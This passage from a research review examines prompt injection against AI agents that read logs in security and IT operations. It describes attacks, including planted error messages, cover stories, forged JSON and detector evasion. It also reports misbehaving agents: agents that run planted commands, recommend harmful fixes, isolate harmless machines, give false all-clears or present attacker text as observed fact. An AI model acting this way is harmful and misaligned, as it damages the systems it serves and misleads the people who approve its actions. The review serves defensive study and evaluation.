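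Oddly, the retriever never found the disguised entry among 50 logs but always found it among 100. Every retrieval rate that Emerging Evaluations Project discusses is 0% or 100%, which suggests that every run of a condition searched the same collection. If so, the 250 runs tested the models many times but the retriever only once, and different background logs might have reversed the result.

Both studies found that an attacker can steer a small model through an ordinary log field without access to the log system. Their results are also consistent with the attack weakening as the model sees more logs. *The blind sentinel* found the attack far more effective with ten logs than with 50 or 100, and Pandey and Bhujang's model saw one entry at a time, with nothing else to dilute the planted text. An attacker can't count on a small batch, but analysts often create one when they narrow a search to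 suspicious events, and a small company may have only a few relevant logs.

The findings on disguise are less consistent. Pandey and Bhujang found that instructions disguised as something legitimate worked much better than crude ones, but in *The blind sentinel* the disguised entry worked slightly worse than the plain one. The attackers' different goals may explain this. Even a plain instruction can get a model to add an email address to a summary, because doing so doesn't contradict the evidence. To get a model to call an obvious attack harmless, the attacker has to supply some reason.

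Repeating the planted entry reduced the attack's success rate from 60.4% to 13.6% in the smallest collection. Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that the models may have treated the copies as noise. Repetition can have a different effect with false claims, as Chen, Ren and colleagues found when they added false sources that appeared independent.

The attack's success rate also varied by model, from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. A model that is bad at following instructions will ignore the attacker's too, so a low rate doesn't necessarily make a model a good choice.

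### Newer models and cover stories

Newer models often resist hidden instructions much better, but they differ widely. *LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested eight models as debugging assistants that read cloud logs and could run commands. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command in 160 trials, while Llama 3.3 70B ran it in 86.2% of them. GPT-4o resisted a crude override in all five trials but obeyed in all five when the text cited an invented company procedure. This matches the pattern in *Poisoning the Watchtower*.

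Microsoft's commercial injection filter detected one of the 32 planted texts and Google's detected none, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. Planted text could also affect a model that resisted the command in it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran other dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the trials with planted text and in none of the trials with harmless logs. Some of that difference may come from the incidents, since the harmless logs described other problems.

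Results for models from the second half of 2026 are mixed. In its September report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the model as its most robust to date on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. According to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the earlier Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. The security company Reco got Claude Fable 5 to follow a forged internal note in a customer record, although the model had been instructed to treat such fields as passive data. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary, lists Mythos 5.1's readiness to accept unverifiable claims of authorisation as a relative weakness.

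None of these four sources reports a test on security logs. Reco's result is the closest, because a forged note in a customer record has the same structure as a forged note in a log field. But a customer record has an owner who can correct it, and an internal note is more plausible there than in a browser description sent by a stranger.

The most direct evidence comes from *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), which simulated a company network modelled on Google's published infrastructure. A model received each alert with up to 25 related events and some background on the people and machines involved. Its prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data. The model could close an alert by classifying it as benign with enough confidence.

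Fixed instructions placed in log fields the attacker controlled had almost no effect. Gemini 4 did not close any attacks because of them, and it classed some of the affected cases as malicious instead. With the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the planted text caused one wrongful closure and prevented three.

Canale then used a second model as an attacker, which wrote new text, received the verdict and tried again. Most of the successful texts were cover stories, such as an authorised debugging session, an invented maintenance ticket or a routine health check. Because these were false claims rather than orders, an instruction to treat the fields as data didn't exclude them.

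Before the attacker added anything, Flash-Lite had closed 19 of the 46 attack cases and Gemini 4 had closed four of 28. Of the remaining cases, Flash-Lite closed 22% after one attempt and 56% within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17% after one attempt and the same share within four. A fixed rule that allowed closure only when the model was at least 90% confident and the alert's risk score was below 0.9 reduced Flash-Lite's 56% to 30% and Gemini 4's 17% to 8%.

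The 17% for Gemini 4 is only four of 24 cases, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 37%. Gemini 4 can also change its verdict when given the same alert twice, so some of the four closures might have happened without the cover story. The attacker could also see the verdict, an advantage a real attacker doesn't normally have. Most attempts made the verdict more severe: 85% of those against Flash-Lite and 81% of those against Gemini 4 ended in "malicious".

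Gemini 4's ordinary mistakes did more damage than the planted text. In a separate test in which no attacker wrote cover stories, it closed 21 of 59 alerts that showed a real attack, which removed 12 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue.

Canale got better results by limiting what the model could decide. In the recommended system, high-risk alerts and rare, severe warnings went straight to analysts. The software also spread evidence of an attack across related people and machines, which produced several alerts per attack. Across three simulated periods, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached an analyst regardless of the model's verdict. An adaptive attacker targeted seven of the other 25 and hid none of them. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but each attack had also raised another alert that the attacker's text couldn't reach.

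A cover story can also contain a detail that the SOC can check. Canale's model had on-call information but no access to maintenance tickets, so it could not distinguish an invented ticket number from a real one. If the ticket system were connected, that claim would move to level 1 of the Verification Boundary, and a single lookup could refute it.

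## Planted error messages that make an operations agent apply a harmful fix

An operations agent looks after running software, such as an online shop, and tries to repair it when something breaks. The industry calls this AIOps, short for "AI for IT operations". Like the log-reading security assistants, these agents read text that outsiders can write, but they also repair systems based on what they read. In an interview on The CyberWire's *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), security researcher Dario Pasquini says these agents have administrator-level privileges and can install software or change a network's routing.

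*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called AIOpsDoom that exploits an operations agent's privileges. The attack causes errors on a website and plants a false explanation and a harmful remedy in the logs. The agent recommended that remedy in 90% of trials.

### From an alert to a repair

An operations agent usually starts work when it receives an alert, for example that a website has returned too many errors within a minute. It then collects logs, metrics (measurements over time, such as memory use) and traces (records of a request's path through the software) over several rounds. Once it is confident, it submits a root cause and a remedy, which either a person or software carries out.

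Commercial products offer both arrangements. Microsoft says its Azure SRE Agent can run any action available through Azure's command line. In review mode, the agent proposes an action and waits for approval. In autonomous mode, it acts first and reports afterwards. AWS's security page for its DevOps Agent describes tools that can open tickets but can't change the customer's systems. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) has since added permissions for changes that an operator approves.

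### How an outsider supplies both the problem and the explanation

The attacker in Pasquini and colleagues' study can only use the target's public website. The attacker has no access to the logs and doesn't know which agent or model will read them.

AIOpsDoom first explores the site and lists the places that accept input. A fuzzer, a program that sends many malformed requests, then puts the attacker's text into those inputs and requests pages that don't exist. Developers usually log errors with the input that caused them, so failed requests are a good way to get text into the logs. In one demonstration, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the attacker's text. The failures can also trigger the alert that activates the agent.

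The planted text has two parts. The "lead" gives a plausible cause for the errors, and the "body" recommends a remedy that would weaken the system. The researchers tested three remedies: adding a software source that the attacker controls, downgrading a program to a version with known flaws, and weakening a security setting.

In the demonstration, the agent looked for network errors, dropped packets and high memory use before it opened the web server's logs. Pasquini and colleagues' August 2025 version includes an example of the agent's notes. Before reading the logs, the agent planned to examine several services. After reading the planted text, it considered the root cause known and planned to submit its findings. Salesforce's search agents also searched less after they read a false document.

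### Why a false diagnosis works better than a command

Pasquini and colleagues call their method adversarial reward-hacking. In ordinary reward hacking, an AI system finds a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the intended job. In the interview, Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets points for collecting dust, so it drops the dust and collects it again. In the adversarial version, the attacker creates the shortcut by giving the agent an easy answer to its task. The name is an analogy, because the agent receives no score during the attack.

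To test whether the false diagnosis mattered, the researchers replaced it with ten standard injection phrases, such as demands to ignore earlier instructions, and kept the harmful remedy. They used the combination of application, agent and model that they considered easiest to attack. None of the attacks succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs, ignored it in 42.9% and ran out of rounds in 3.6%.

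These percentages correspond to 28 runs, although ten phrases tried three times each should give 30. Even with no successes in 28 runs, the true success rate could be as high as about 10%, but that is far below the rate for false diagnoses. In the main tests, the agents recognised only a few of the 180 attacks.

The researchers attribute the difference to the agent's task, which requires a cause and a remedy but conflicts with a command to ignore instructions. This fits the results on log labels, where a forged note worked far better than a direct override. But the researchers' comparison removed the diagnosis and also added phrases that models have learned to resist, so either change could explain the difference. Testing the remedy alone would show how much the diagnosis contributes.

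The planted text makes a false claim and also recommends an action. The fuzzer adds labels that present the text as a hint or solution, and according to the 2025 version, these labels helped most against more capable models. The results therefore don't show how often an agent would choose a harmful repair if the text gave only a false cause.

Some of the false diagnoses were technically weak. The one in the demonstration blamed "page not found" errors on the server's support for encrypted connections. A browser and a server normally set up encryption before the browser requests a page, so a failure at that stage would prevent the server from sending a "page not found" error. This claim belongs at level 2 of the Verification Boundary because the model could have rejected it using general knowledge. One agent instead invented a mechanism by which an encryption failure could cause such errors.

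The test conditions also favoured the attacker. The applications had no real fault, so the agents had no genuine technical cause to find instead of the planted one. The correct diagnosis was that someone was sending bad requests, and agents often reached it when the planted text was a crude command. The researchers didn't test the attack during a real outage, when the logs would also contain evidence of the true cause.

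### Success rates by application, agent and model

The evaluation used AIOpsLab, a collection of test applications and agents. One agent uses the ReAct method. The other, Flash, also supervises its own workflow and can use past failures to guide later actions. Both can read telemetry and run commands. Three applications, two agents, two models and three remedies gave 36 combinations, and the researchers ran each five times, for 180 trials.

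| Factor | Setting | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Application | SocialNet, a social network | 97% |
| | AstronomyShop, an online shop | 92% |
| | HotelReservation, a booking site | 82% |
| Agent | ReAct | 91% |
| | Flash | 89% |
| Model | GPT-4o | 96% |
| | GPT-4.1 | 84% |
| Remedy | Add the attacker's software source | 88% |
| | Weaken a setting | 88% |
| | Downgrade a program | 93% |

A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed remedy matched the attacker's, so the 90% average measures how often the agent recommended the harmful fix, not how often a system was compromised. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, judged whether the remedies matched. The researchers checked 20 of its judgements by hand and found no errors.

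HotelReservation was the hardest target because an outsider could write only to its traces, which recorded nothing except web addresses. Spaces and many other characters appear as codes in web addresses, which made the planted text harder to read. AstronomyShop produced so much other telemetry that the agent sometimes didn't see the planted entries.

Planting more entries did not always make the attack succeed more often. The fuzzer produced about 75 entries per 100 requests on SocialNet, 22 on HotelReservation and 5.5 on AstronomyShop. Yet the attack had a higher success rate on AstronomyShop than on HotelReservation, which suggests that a few readable entries work better than many garbled ones.

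Flash's extra supervision made almost no difference. The gap between the two models is larger and probably real, but even Flash with GPT-4.1 recommended the attacker's remedy in 82.2% of trials. The researchers also tested this pairing during a routine inspection, without an alert, and the attack succeeded in 11 of 15 trials. In the 2025 version, the same pairing responded to an alert about repeated failed logins, a kind of alert that SOCs also receive, and the attack succeeded in all ten trials.

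GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models, and Shah's tests of debugging agents suggest that some newer ones are much safer. GPT-4o tried to run the planted command in 52.5% of trials and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, compared with 8.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are not directly comparable with Pasquini and colleagues' because Shah counted attempts to run the command and included cruder planted texts.

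Recognising an attack didn't always prevent harm in Shah's tests. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and then tried to run the rest, which would have changed a production setting. When Shah told the agents to report their findings without making repairs, most of them almost entirely stopped running planted commands. But Shah didn't count how often their reports recommended those commands, which a person might then run.

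Attackers can also mislead coding agents with fake errors. The Hacker News (2026) describes an attack in which the security company Tenet sent false reports to Sentry, a service that collects software errors. Sentry accepts reports from anyone who has a project's public key. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor mistook the reports for real repair advice and ran the attacker's code.

### What injection detectors missed

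Pasquini and colleagues checked their planted text with three detectors, applying each to one line of output at a time.

| Detector | Developer | Planted text detected |
|---|---|---|
| PromptShields | Microsoft | 0% |
| Prompt-Guard 2 | Meta | 0% |
| DataSentinel | Academic researchers | 15% |

None of the detectors flagged any clean text. The researchers suggest that the detectors missed planted text because it supports the agent's task instead of replacing it, and because the detectors were trained mainly on ordinary prose, which looks very different from logs. Shah's results support the second explanation, since detectors that missed commands inside logs caught the same commands outside them. Pasquini and colleagues didn't run that comparison, so it's unclear how much each cause contributed in their tests.

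*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) presents a filter designed for logs that raised detection from 25.0% to 94.5% on attack texts its developers collected for SOCs, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless text. An attacker can still plant dozens of entries and needs only one to get through. The filter would probably catch most of them, and those detections could alert an operator to the rest.

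### True details in a false diagnosis

The agents often added accurate information about the system to the attacker's explanation. In the demonstration, the planted text blamed the web server in general terms. The agent looked up the server's exact type and version and included them in its diagnosis. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the report.

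The version number shows which server is running but is not evidence that the server caused the errors. It also wasn't necessarily secret, although Pasquini and colleagues describe such details as not publicly available. In the failed-login test from the 2025 version, the attacker's own text included the same server version. Attackers can often learn such details by scanning a system from outside.

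The agents also made the source of the explanation look more reliable than it was. In one HotelReservation trial, the agent reported that the server didn't support the current encryption, "as observed in the traces collected". This claim was probably based only on text the attacker had put in a web address. The report presented that text as an observation about the server, so the approver couldn't tell that an outsider had written it.

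*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) identifies a similar risk for systems that investigate intrusions. An analyst may accept a fabricated finding because the system's other findings are well supported. Pasquini and colleagues expect the details that agents add to help a false remedy get past human reviewers, but they didn't test this with people or measure how often agents added them.

The report would protect an approver better if it quoted the log entry behind its diagnosis. In the demonstration, the entry recorded a failed attempt to follow another user, with the repair advice where that user's name belonged, and an engineer would probably find that suspicious at once. It would also help to check the cause separately from the facts around it, for example by looking at which pages the failed requests were for.

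Operators can also start approving proposals out of habit. Microsoft advises customers to keep its agent in review mode for two to four weeks, then switch a trigger to autonomous mode if they consistently approve its proposals. It recommends keeping security alerts under review, but the main AIOpsDoom tests triggered an alert about website errors, which a customer might not classify as a security matter. A good record on past website errors is also weak evidence of what the agent will do when an attacker causes the errors and writes the explanation.

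### How AIOpsShield hides outsiders' text

Pasquini and colleagues' defence, AIOpsShield, replaces text from outsiders before the agent reads it. It doesn't need to recognise an attack, because it treats harmless and malicious text the same way. The setup takes place before the agent goes into service:

1. AIOpsDoom's crawler lists the places where the application accepts input, and developers can add any that it missed.
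2. The fuzzer sends requests that contain a unique, harmless marker in place of an attack.
3. AIOpsShield searches the logs, metrics and traces for the marker, including copies in a different encoding.
4. For each type of entry that contains the marker, the software creates a template that separates the fixed wording from the variable fields. It labels the fields where the marker appeared as untrusted.

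A language model writes the templates for loosely structured logs. Real attacks won't look like the marker, so the software gives the model five versions of each entry, with random characters replacing the marker, and checks that the template matches them. The researchers recommend that a person also check the templates.

When the agent later requests telemetry, AIOpsShield compares each entry with the templates and replaces every untrusted value with a neutral name. The entry for a failed login might then read "User#12 is not registered", whatever the attacker typed as the user name. The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that one account failed to log in 50 times. Human investigators can still access the original logs.

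The protection follows from what the agent can see. Suppose an entry consists of trusted fields t and an outsider's text u. The agent receives

(t, ν(u)),

where ν(u) is the neutral name for u. If the attacker sends a different text u′ and it gets the same name, the agent's input is identical, so the wording can't affect its decision. The attacker can still control how many errors occur and when. A flood of failures might lead the agent to restart a healthy service, for example, and AIOpsShield wouldn't prevent that.

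The neutral names may also appear in the agent's report. The 2025 version describes a final step that restores the original values, but warns against using it if a second agent will read the report. That agent would then receive the attacker's text without protection.

### Effect on attacks and normal work

AIOpsShield created 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. When Pasquini and colleagues repeated the attacks, none succeeded. This result confirms that the replacement works, but it is a weak test of coverage because the attack and the defence used the same crawler and fuzzer. Any input the fuzzer missed during setup was probably missing from the attack too.

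An attacker could find an input that the fuzzer didn't try. The researchers argue that this is unlikely after a thorough setup, because defenders can read the application's source code and attackers usually can't. The setup works only while the templates match the software, so a company would need to repeat it when an update adds inputs or changes the log format.

To measure AIOpsShield's effect on normal work, Pasquini and colleagues ran Flash with GPT-4.1 three times on each of 12 repair-related tasks, without any attack. The agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. They consider the difference insignificant, which is reasonable for a gap of one run, but the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in the success rate.

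Five of the 12 tasks couldn't have shown AIOpsShield reducing the agent's performance, because the agent failed them every time without it. These five included all three tasks that required the agent to analyse the cause of a fault, which is the work AIOpsDoom interferes with. The faults were also internal, such as a wrong network port or a missing database user, so the text that AIOpsShield hides probably did little to help diagnose them.

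### Data that the agent needs to read

AIOpsShield depends on the assumption that text written by outsiders is rarely useful for finding a fault. This is often true when a server runs out of memory, but not when a particular customer's input crashes the software. After AIOpsShield masks that input, an agent could see that every crash involved the same value, but not what was unusual about it.

Replacing text with placeholders is a much bigger problem in security logs, because the attacker's text is often the main evidence. The requested address can show that someone tried to reach files outside a website's permitted folders, and the browser description can identify a known attack tool. If a triage agent sees only "Path#7" and "Useragent#42", it may be unable to distinguish an attack from a broken link. Pasquini and colleagues expect AIOpsDoom's techniques to transfer readily to SOC agents,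 but they didn't test AIOpsShield on those agents.

An agent could still recognise password guessing from many failed logins on one account if the times and network addresses remained visible. A SOC could also have conventional detection software read the original text and pass the agent only a category, such as "attempt to reach a forbidden folder". This would preserve more information without exposing the agent to the attacker's wording, but the agent would learn only about attacks that the software recognised.

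Free text is harder to mask. A customer's support ticket may trigger an operations agent, which reads the ticket for its description of the problem. Sentry's error reports have a similar weakness because an outsider can write the whole report, not just one field. AWS makes its customers responsible for ensuring that connected data sources contain trusted data, but a public website can't ensure that if its error logs record what visitors type.

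Response procedures and exploit write-ups can't go through this kind of filter either, because an agent reads them for their content. If someone moved the restart step in the workstation procedure, AIOpsShield would have no untrusted field to replace.

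## Incident-response agents that act on planted evidence

An incident-response agent has to read text that attackers wrote, because its evidence includes phishing emails and malicious log entries. It may also have the authority to isolate machines, block domains or lock people out of their accounts. An attacker could get such an agent to cut off something the company needs or to ignore an intrusion. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) mainly measured wrong actions, while *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima) measured false all-clears.

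### An attack that continues while the agent investigates

OpenSec is a simulator in which an agent has 15 steps to investigate and contain an attack. The attack starts with a phishing email. The attacker then uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches the company's data and tries to send it out. A second language model plays the attacker, and fixed rules limit its moves at each stage. The attack advances unless the defending agent stops it.

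At each step, the defending agent can search the logs, open an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a domain, reset an account or submit its report. A program then compares the agent's containment actions with a list of correct targets. An agent that recommends isolating a machine but doesn't isolate it gets no credit for containment.

Barnes uses these measures, where an episode is one complete run of a scenario:

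- The containment rate is the share of episodes in which the agent takes at least one containment action.
- The false positive rate is the share of episodes in which it takes at least one containment action against a wrong target.
- The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions that the agent took after obtaining trusted evidence about the target.
- The injection violation rate is the share of episodes in which the agent reads planted text and then makes a tool call containing something from it, such as a domain name that appears nowhere else.

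A "false positive" here means that the agent acted against something harmless, often in addition to the right target. It does not mean that the agent responded to a false alarm, since every scenario contains a real attack. An episode with one wrongly blocked domain counts the same toward the false-positive rate as one with three wrongly isolated machines.

The first four rows of the table show the models in the paper. Barnes added the others in *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026). Each model ran for 40 episodes. The last column counts only violations caused by planted text that fitted the context, such as a fake security advisory.

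| Model | Any containment | Wrong containment | Wrong, when it contained anything | Actions after trusted evidence | Violations, contextual text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% | 15% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 35.2% | 15% |
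| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 26.7% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 72.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 62.6% | 45% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the first four models, which is why Barnes describes it as partly calibrated. The rate is low largely because the model took no containment action in 15 of its 40 episodes. In the 25 episodes where it did act, it hit a wrong target 18 times (72%), slightly more often than DeepSeek.

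Looking for evidence first didn't prevent wrong actions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most likely to obtain trusted evidence about a target machine before acting, yet it took a wrong action in 92.5% of episodes. An agent counted as having obtained trusted evidence if it had read anything trustworthy about the machine, even if that evidence didn't implicate the machine.

The exact percentages differ between versions of the paper. A version dated 3 February 2026 gives much higher rates for the first four models, with wrong containment in 72% to 97% of episodes and violations of all kinds in 38% to 78%. DeepSeek's wrong-containment rate was 90% in that version and is 65% in the table. The set of evaluation scenarios also grew from 40 to 60. Only 20 of the 60 are at the standard difficulty level, but Barnes reports 40 standard episodes per model, so each model may have played the same scenarios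 twice.

The models are also old, and some were tested at a disadvantage. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ran without explicit reasoning, and every model's replies were limited to 600 tokens.

### How much the planted text contributed

It is tempting to conclude that attackers tricked the models into these wrong actions. OpenSec can't establish that, because every scenario contains planted text. The effect of the text is

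P(wrong action | planted text) − P(wrong action | same scenario without it),

and Barnes measured only the first term. If a model isolated a harmless machine in 80% of episodes with or without the text, the effect would be zero.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that much of the problem has causes other than planted text. The model committed violations in eight episodes, all involving contextual text, but took wrong containment actions in 18. In at least ten of those 18, it made no tool call that repeated anything from the planted text. Barnes blames habits from training. GPT-5.2 kept isolating the same type of machine and blocking harmless billing and personnel domains, usually without first searching for evidence about them. The prompt may also have contributed, since it listed every containment tool with usage examples.

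*SIR-Bench* (2026) provides a rough comparison from tests without prompt injection. Its agent correctly dismissed 73.4% of false alarms and wrongly accepted the rest as real. However, SIR-Bench scored verdicts, and a wrong verdict does less immediate damage than isolating a server by mistake.

The planted text could still have contributed in the ten episodes without a violation. A fake warning might make a model more likely to isolate machines that the warning never mentions. In one episode Barnes calls representative, GPT-5.2 read the planted text at step 3 and began containment at step 4. That timing fits a model that reacted to the text, but also one that always acts early.

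The violation rate can be too high or too low. Barnes's definition counts an agent that searches the logs for a planted domain to check it, but not one that believes a cover story and leaves the attacker alone, because the second agent makes no tool call containing the planted content. Repeating the same 40 episodes without the planted text would be a simple way to measure the text's effect on wrong actions.

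### Forensic agents that report a clean machine

In Nakajima's study, the attacker already controls a Windows machine and wants to mislead the agent that examines it. The agent uses Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines and can run commands on them with high privileges.

Velociraptor's results reach the model as JSON, a format that uses brackets and quotation marks to show where each piece of data begins and ends. The attacker's text imitates the end of a result, so the model doesn't recognize what follows as evidence. Pandey and Bhujang used the same idea in their log entries with forged structure. Nakajima put the text in the settings of a scheduled task, which Windows starts automatically, and in the reply from a web server whose connection the agent investigated as suspicious.

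In the demonstrations, the agent reported that it had found no threat, flagged a legitimate Microsoft task as a threat and invented a reason, or ran the attacker's program through Velociraptor. The attacker could then use Velociraptor's privileges to take over the machine, reach connected Linux machines and send data out of the company.

Nakajima measured only the false all-clear, running 50 trials for each combination of model and analyst request. The requests are listed from least to most casual.

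| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured JSON answer | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual look | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

Qwen3 went from never giving the false all-clear to giving it every time, although the planted text and the machine were the same. A SOC that tested its agent with only one carefully written request would learn little about how the agent responds when an analyst types a shorter one.

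Nakajima concludes that a strict output format reduces the attack's success rate to about 0% across all models, although gpt-oss-120B still gave the false answer in six of 50 trials. The format may explain only part of the reduction, because the structured request also named warning signs, such as odd file paths, and included a sample answer that called a task suspicious. A model that followed the sample would resist the attack, but it would also report threats on clean machines, for which Nakajima gives no results. In Pandey and Bhujang's tests, restricting the answer to fixed labels let more forged notes through, so a fixed format isn't reliable protection by itself.

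Nakajima also recommends limiting the agent's privileges and having a person review its answers. Velociraptor's investigator role lets an agent collect evidence but not run arbitrary commands, which prevents the takeover but not false reports. The suggested review checklist doesn't prevent them either. The reviewer checks whether the answer has the right format, contains suspicious commands or goes beyond the expected scope, and a false "no threat detected" in the right format passes all three checks. To catch it, the reviewer would have to look at the scheduled tasks, which is the work the agent was supposed to do.

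### Fixed rules for critical systems

In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington assumes that attackers will sometimes mislead the agent and tries to limit the damage. Addington's system, Agent-Lock, sits between the agent and the software that carries out its actions. It uses fixed rules to allow an action, block it or send it to a person.

The main rule protects "Tier-0" assets, such as the domain controllers that handle logins for a whole company:

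block action a if a ∈ Disruptive and target(a) ∈ Tier-0.

Addington proves that an attacker who alters one log record per decision can't make the agent disrupt a Tier-0 machine. The altered record may change what the agent proposes, but the rule depends only on the action and the company's inventory, and a machine missing from the inventory counts as Tier-0. By the same reasoning, the guarantee should hold for any number of altered records. It fails if the inventory is wrong, the attacker can edit it, or an action has side effects that the rules don't cover.

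Less critical machines depend on a trust score. The agent has to cite evidence for a disruptive action, and the source of that evidence needs a score τ above a threshold. After each incident, Agent-Lock updates the score:

τ_new = (1 − η) · τ_old + η · y.

Here y is 1 if the evidence proved good and 0 if it proved bad, and η controls how fast the score changes. Each field in each source, such as the browser description in a web server's log, has its own score.

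This creates a weakness, because text from an attacker is often good evidence. A browser description may correctly identify a known attack tool, for example. Suppose τ starts at 0.5, the threshold is 0.8 and η is 0.1. Nine correct detections would raise the score to

1 − 0.5 · 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.81.

The field would then be trusted enough to justify isolating a machine, even though outsiders can still write anything in it.

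Addington tested a GPT-4 agent on 50 synthetic cases, running each case five times. The deceptive cases were ten logs with planted instructions and five forged logs that implicated the company's own machines.

| Result | No protection | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action on 20 clear threats | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong action on 15 harmless anomalies | 14% | 10% | 0% |
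| Wrong action on 15 deceptive cases | 22% | 18% | 0% |

Agent-Lock blocked 6% of valid actions and added an average of 54 milliseconds, which is little compared with the two to five seconds the model needed. It avoided errors in all 15 deceptive cases, which is encouraging, but with so few cases the true failure rate could still be as high as about 18%.

When Addington turned off the check on the source of the evidence, eight of the ten planted instructions succeeded. That is hard to reconcile with the table, where an agent with no protection took a wrong action in only 22% of deceptive cases. The extra test may have counted an attack as successful if any of the case's five runs went wrong.

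### A short list of permitted remedies

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* describes a system that stops the model from writing commands. The model instead chooses from six remedies: block an address, stop a process, quarantine a file, delete a file, disable an account or run a prepared script. It also supplies a target, such as the address to block.

Ordinary software then checks that the remedy is on the list and that the target has the right format. It inserts the target into a prepared command and checks the result for forbidden programs and characters. An attacker who fully controlled the model's output would still have to choose a remedy from the list.

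The system also includes an injection filter. Its 94.5% detection rate is weak evidence that it would catch cover stories, because the developers took the 200 attack texts from general collections of harmful requests, embedded them in log entries, and disguised only some of them. The filter also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, because a request that passes needs three model calls instead of one. Screening requests with a small model first cut the median to 0.18 seconds but lowered detection to 58.0%. The developers recommend the system only for responses that can wait or that a person approves.

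They also simulated three attacks on a working installation. The 54 alerts led to 41 proposed actions.

| Attack | Proposed actions | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | Right remedy, right target |
| Running a malicious command | 1 process to stop | Right remedy, wrong target |
| Using a valid account | 4 address blocks | Wrong remedy; the account needed disabling |

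The software carried out none of these actions, because the developers had set it to require manual approval. They expect the format check would have rejected the wrong process, but the test didn't reach that check. The four address blocks were on the list and had valid targets, so they would have passed. The attacker could then have logged in to the same account from another address.

### Permitted actions that still do harm

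A format check can confirm that a target is an internet address, but not that the address belongs to an attacker. Suppose an attacker forges log entries that make a company's payment provider look like the source of an attack. The agent then proposes blocking the provider's address, and the remedy, target and command are all valid. The paper credits its argument validator with stopping attacker-induced actions against harmless assets, but the checks it describes would allow this block.

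Agent-Lock might not stop it either. Its inventory covers the company's own machines, and its sample rule for address blocks checks only whether the evidence has a high enough trust score. Agent-Lock does require a plan for undoing each action, which limits the damage from a blocked address but doesn't recover the payments that failed in the meantime. An agent can't undo the deletion of a file that investigators needed as evidence, and the other system includes deletion among its six permitted remedies.

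A correct action can also unexpectedly cut off an agent's monitoring. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), blocking a machine's traffic stopped the machine from sending alerts to the SOC, so the agent could no longer see anything that happened there. An attacker who foresaw this could provoke a justified block to work unobserved. Agent-Lock has a rule against sequences of actions that would disconnect monitoring or login systems, but Addington tested only the checks on single actions.

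Both systems can send a proposal to a person, as RAG-H's approval gate does. The approver could catch the error by checking the payment provider's published list of addresses. But the proposal would look ordinary, and it might include accurate details like those that agents added in the AIOpsDoom tests.

### When the agent does nothing

Limits on actions can't help when the agent proposes no action. In all 15 OpenSec episodes in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no containment action, the attacker reached the final stage of the attack, trying to send data out. OpenSec's violation rate wouldn't show whether planted text had persuaded the model not to act.

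Agent-Lock can cause inaction. If an attacker takes over a domain controller, isolating it may be the right response, but the main rule blocks that. In Addington's algorithm, a blocked action sends the agent an error message and creates a log entry, but only an escalated action alerts a person. Escalating these cases instead would keep the protection and let an analyst decide.

Models also miss attacks when nobody tries to deceive them, as Gemini 4 did in Canale's tests. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse, showing analysts no alert for 17 of 39 detected attacks. The fixed rule on confidence and risk recovered six of those 17 but added 4.6 false alarms a day.

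The way developers score an agent in training can push it towards either mistake. OpenSec gives one point for each correct containment action and subtracts half a point for each wrong one, up to a maximum of one point for each type of action. Missing an attack costs nothing. Isolating the attacked machine and ten healthy ones therefore scores

1 − 1 = 0,

the same as isolating none. Barnes trained a small Qwen model on OpenSec's full score, which also rewards correct findings and penalises violations and delay. The trained model took wrong containment actions in 70% of episodes. Barnes reports no results for the same model before training, so the scoring may not be the cause.

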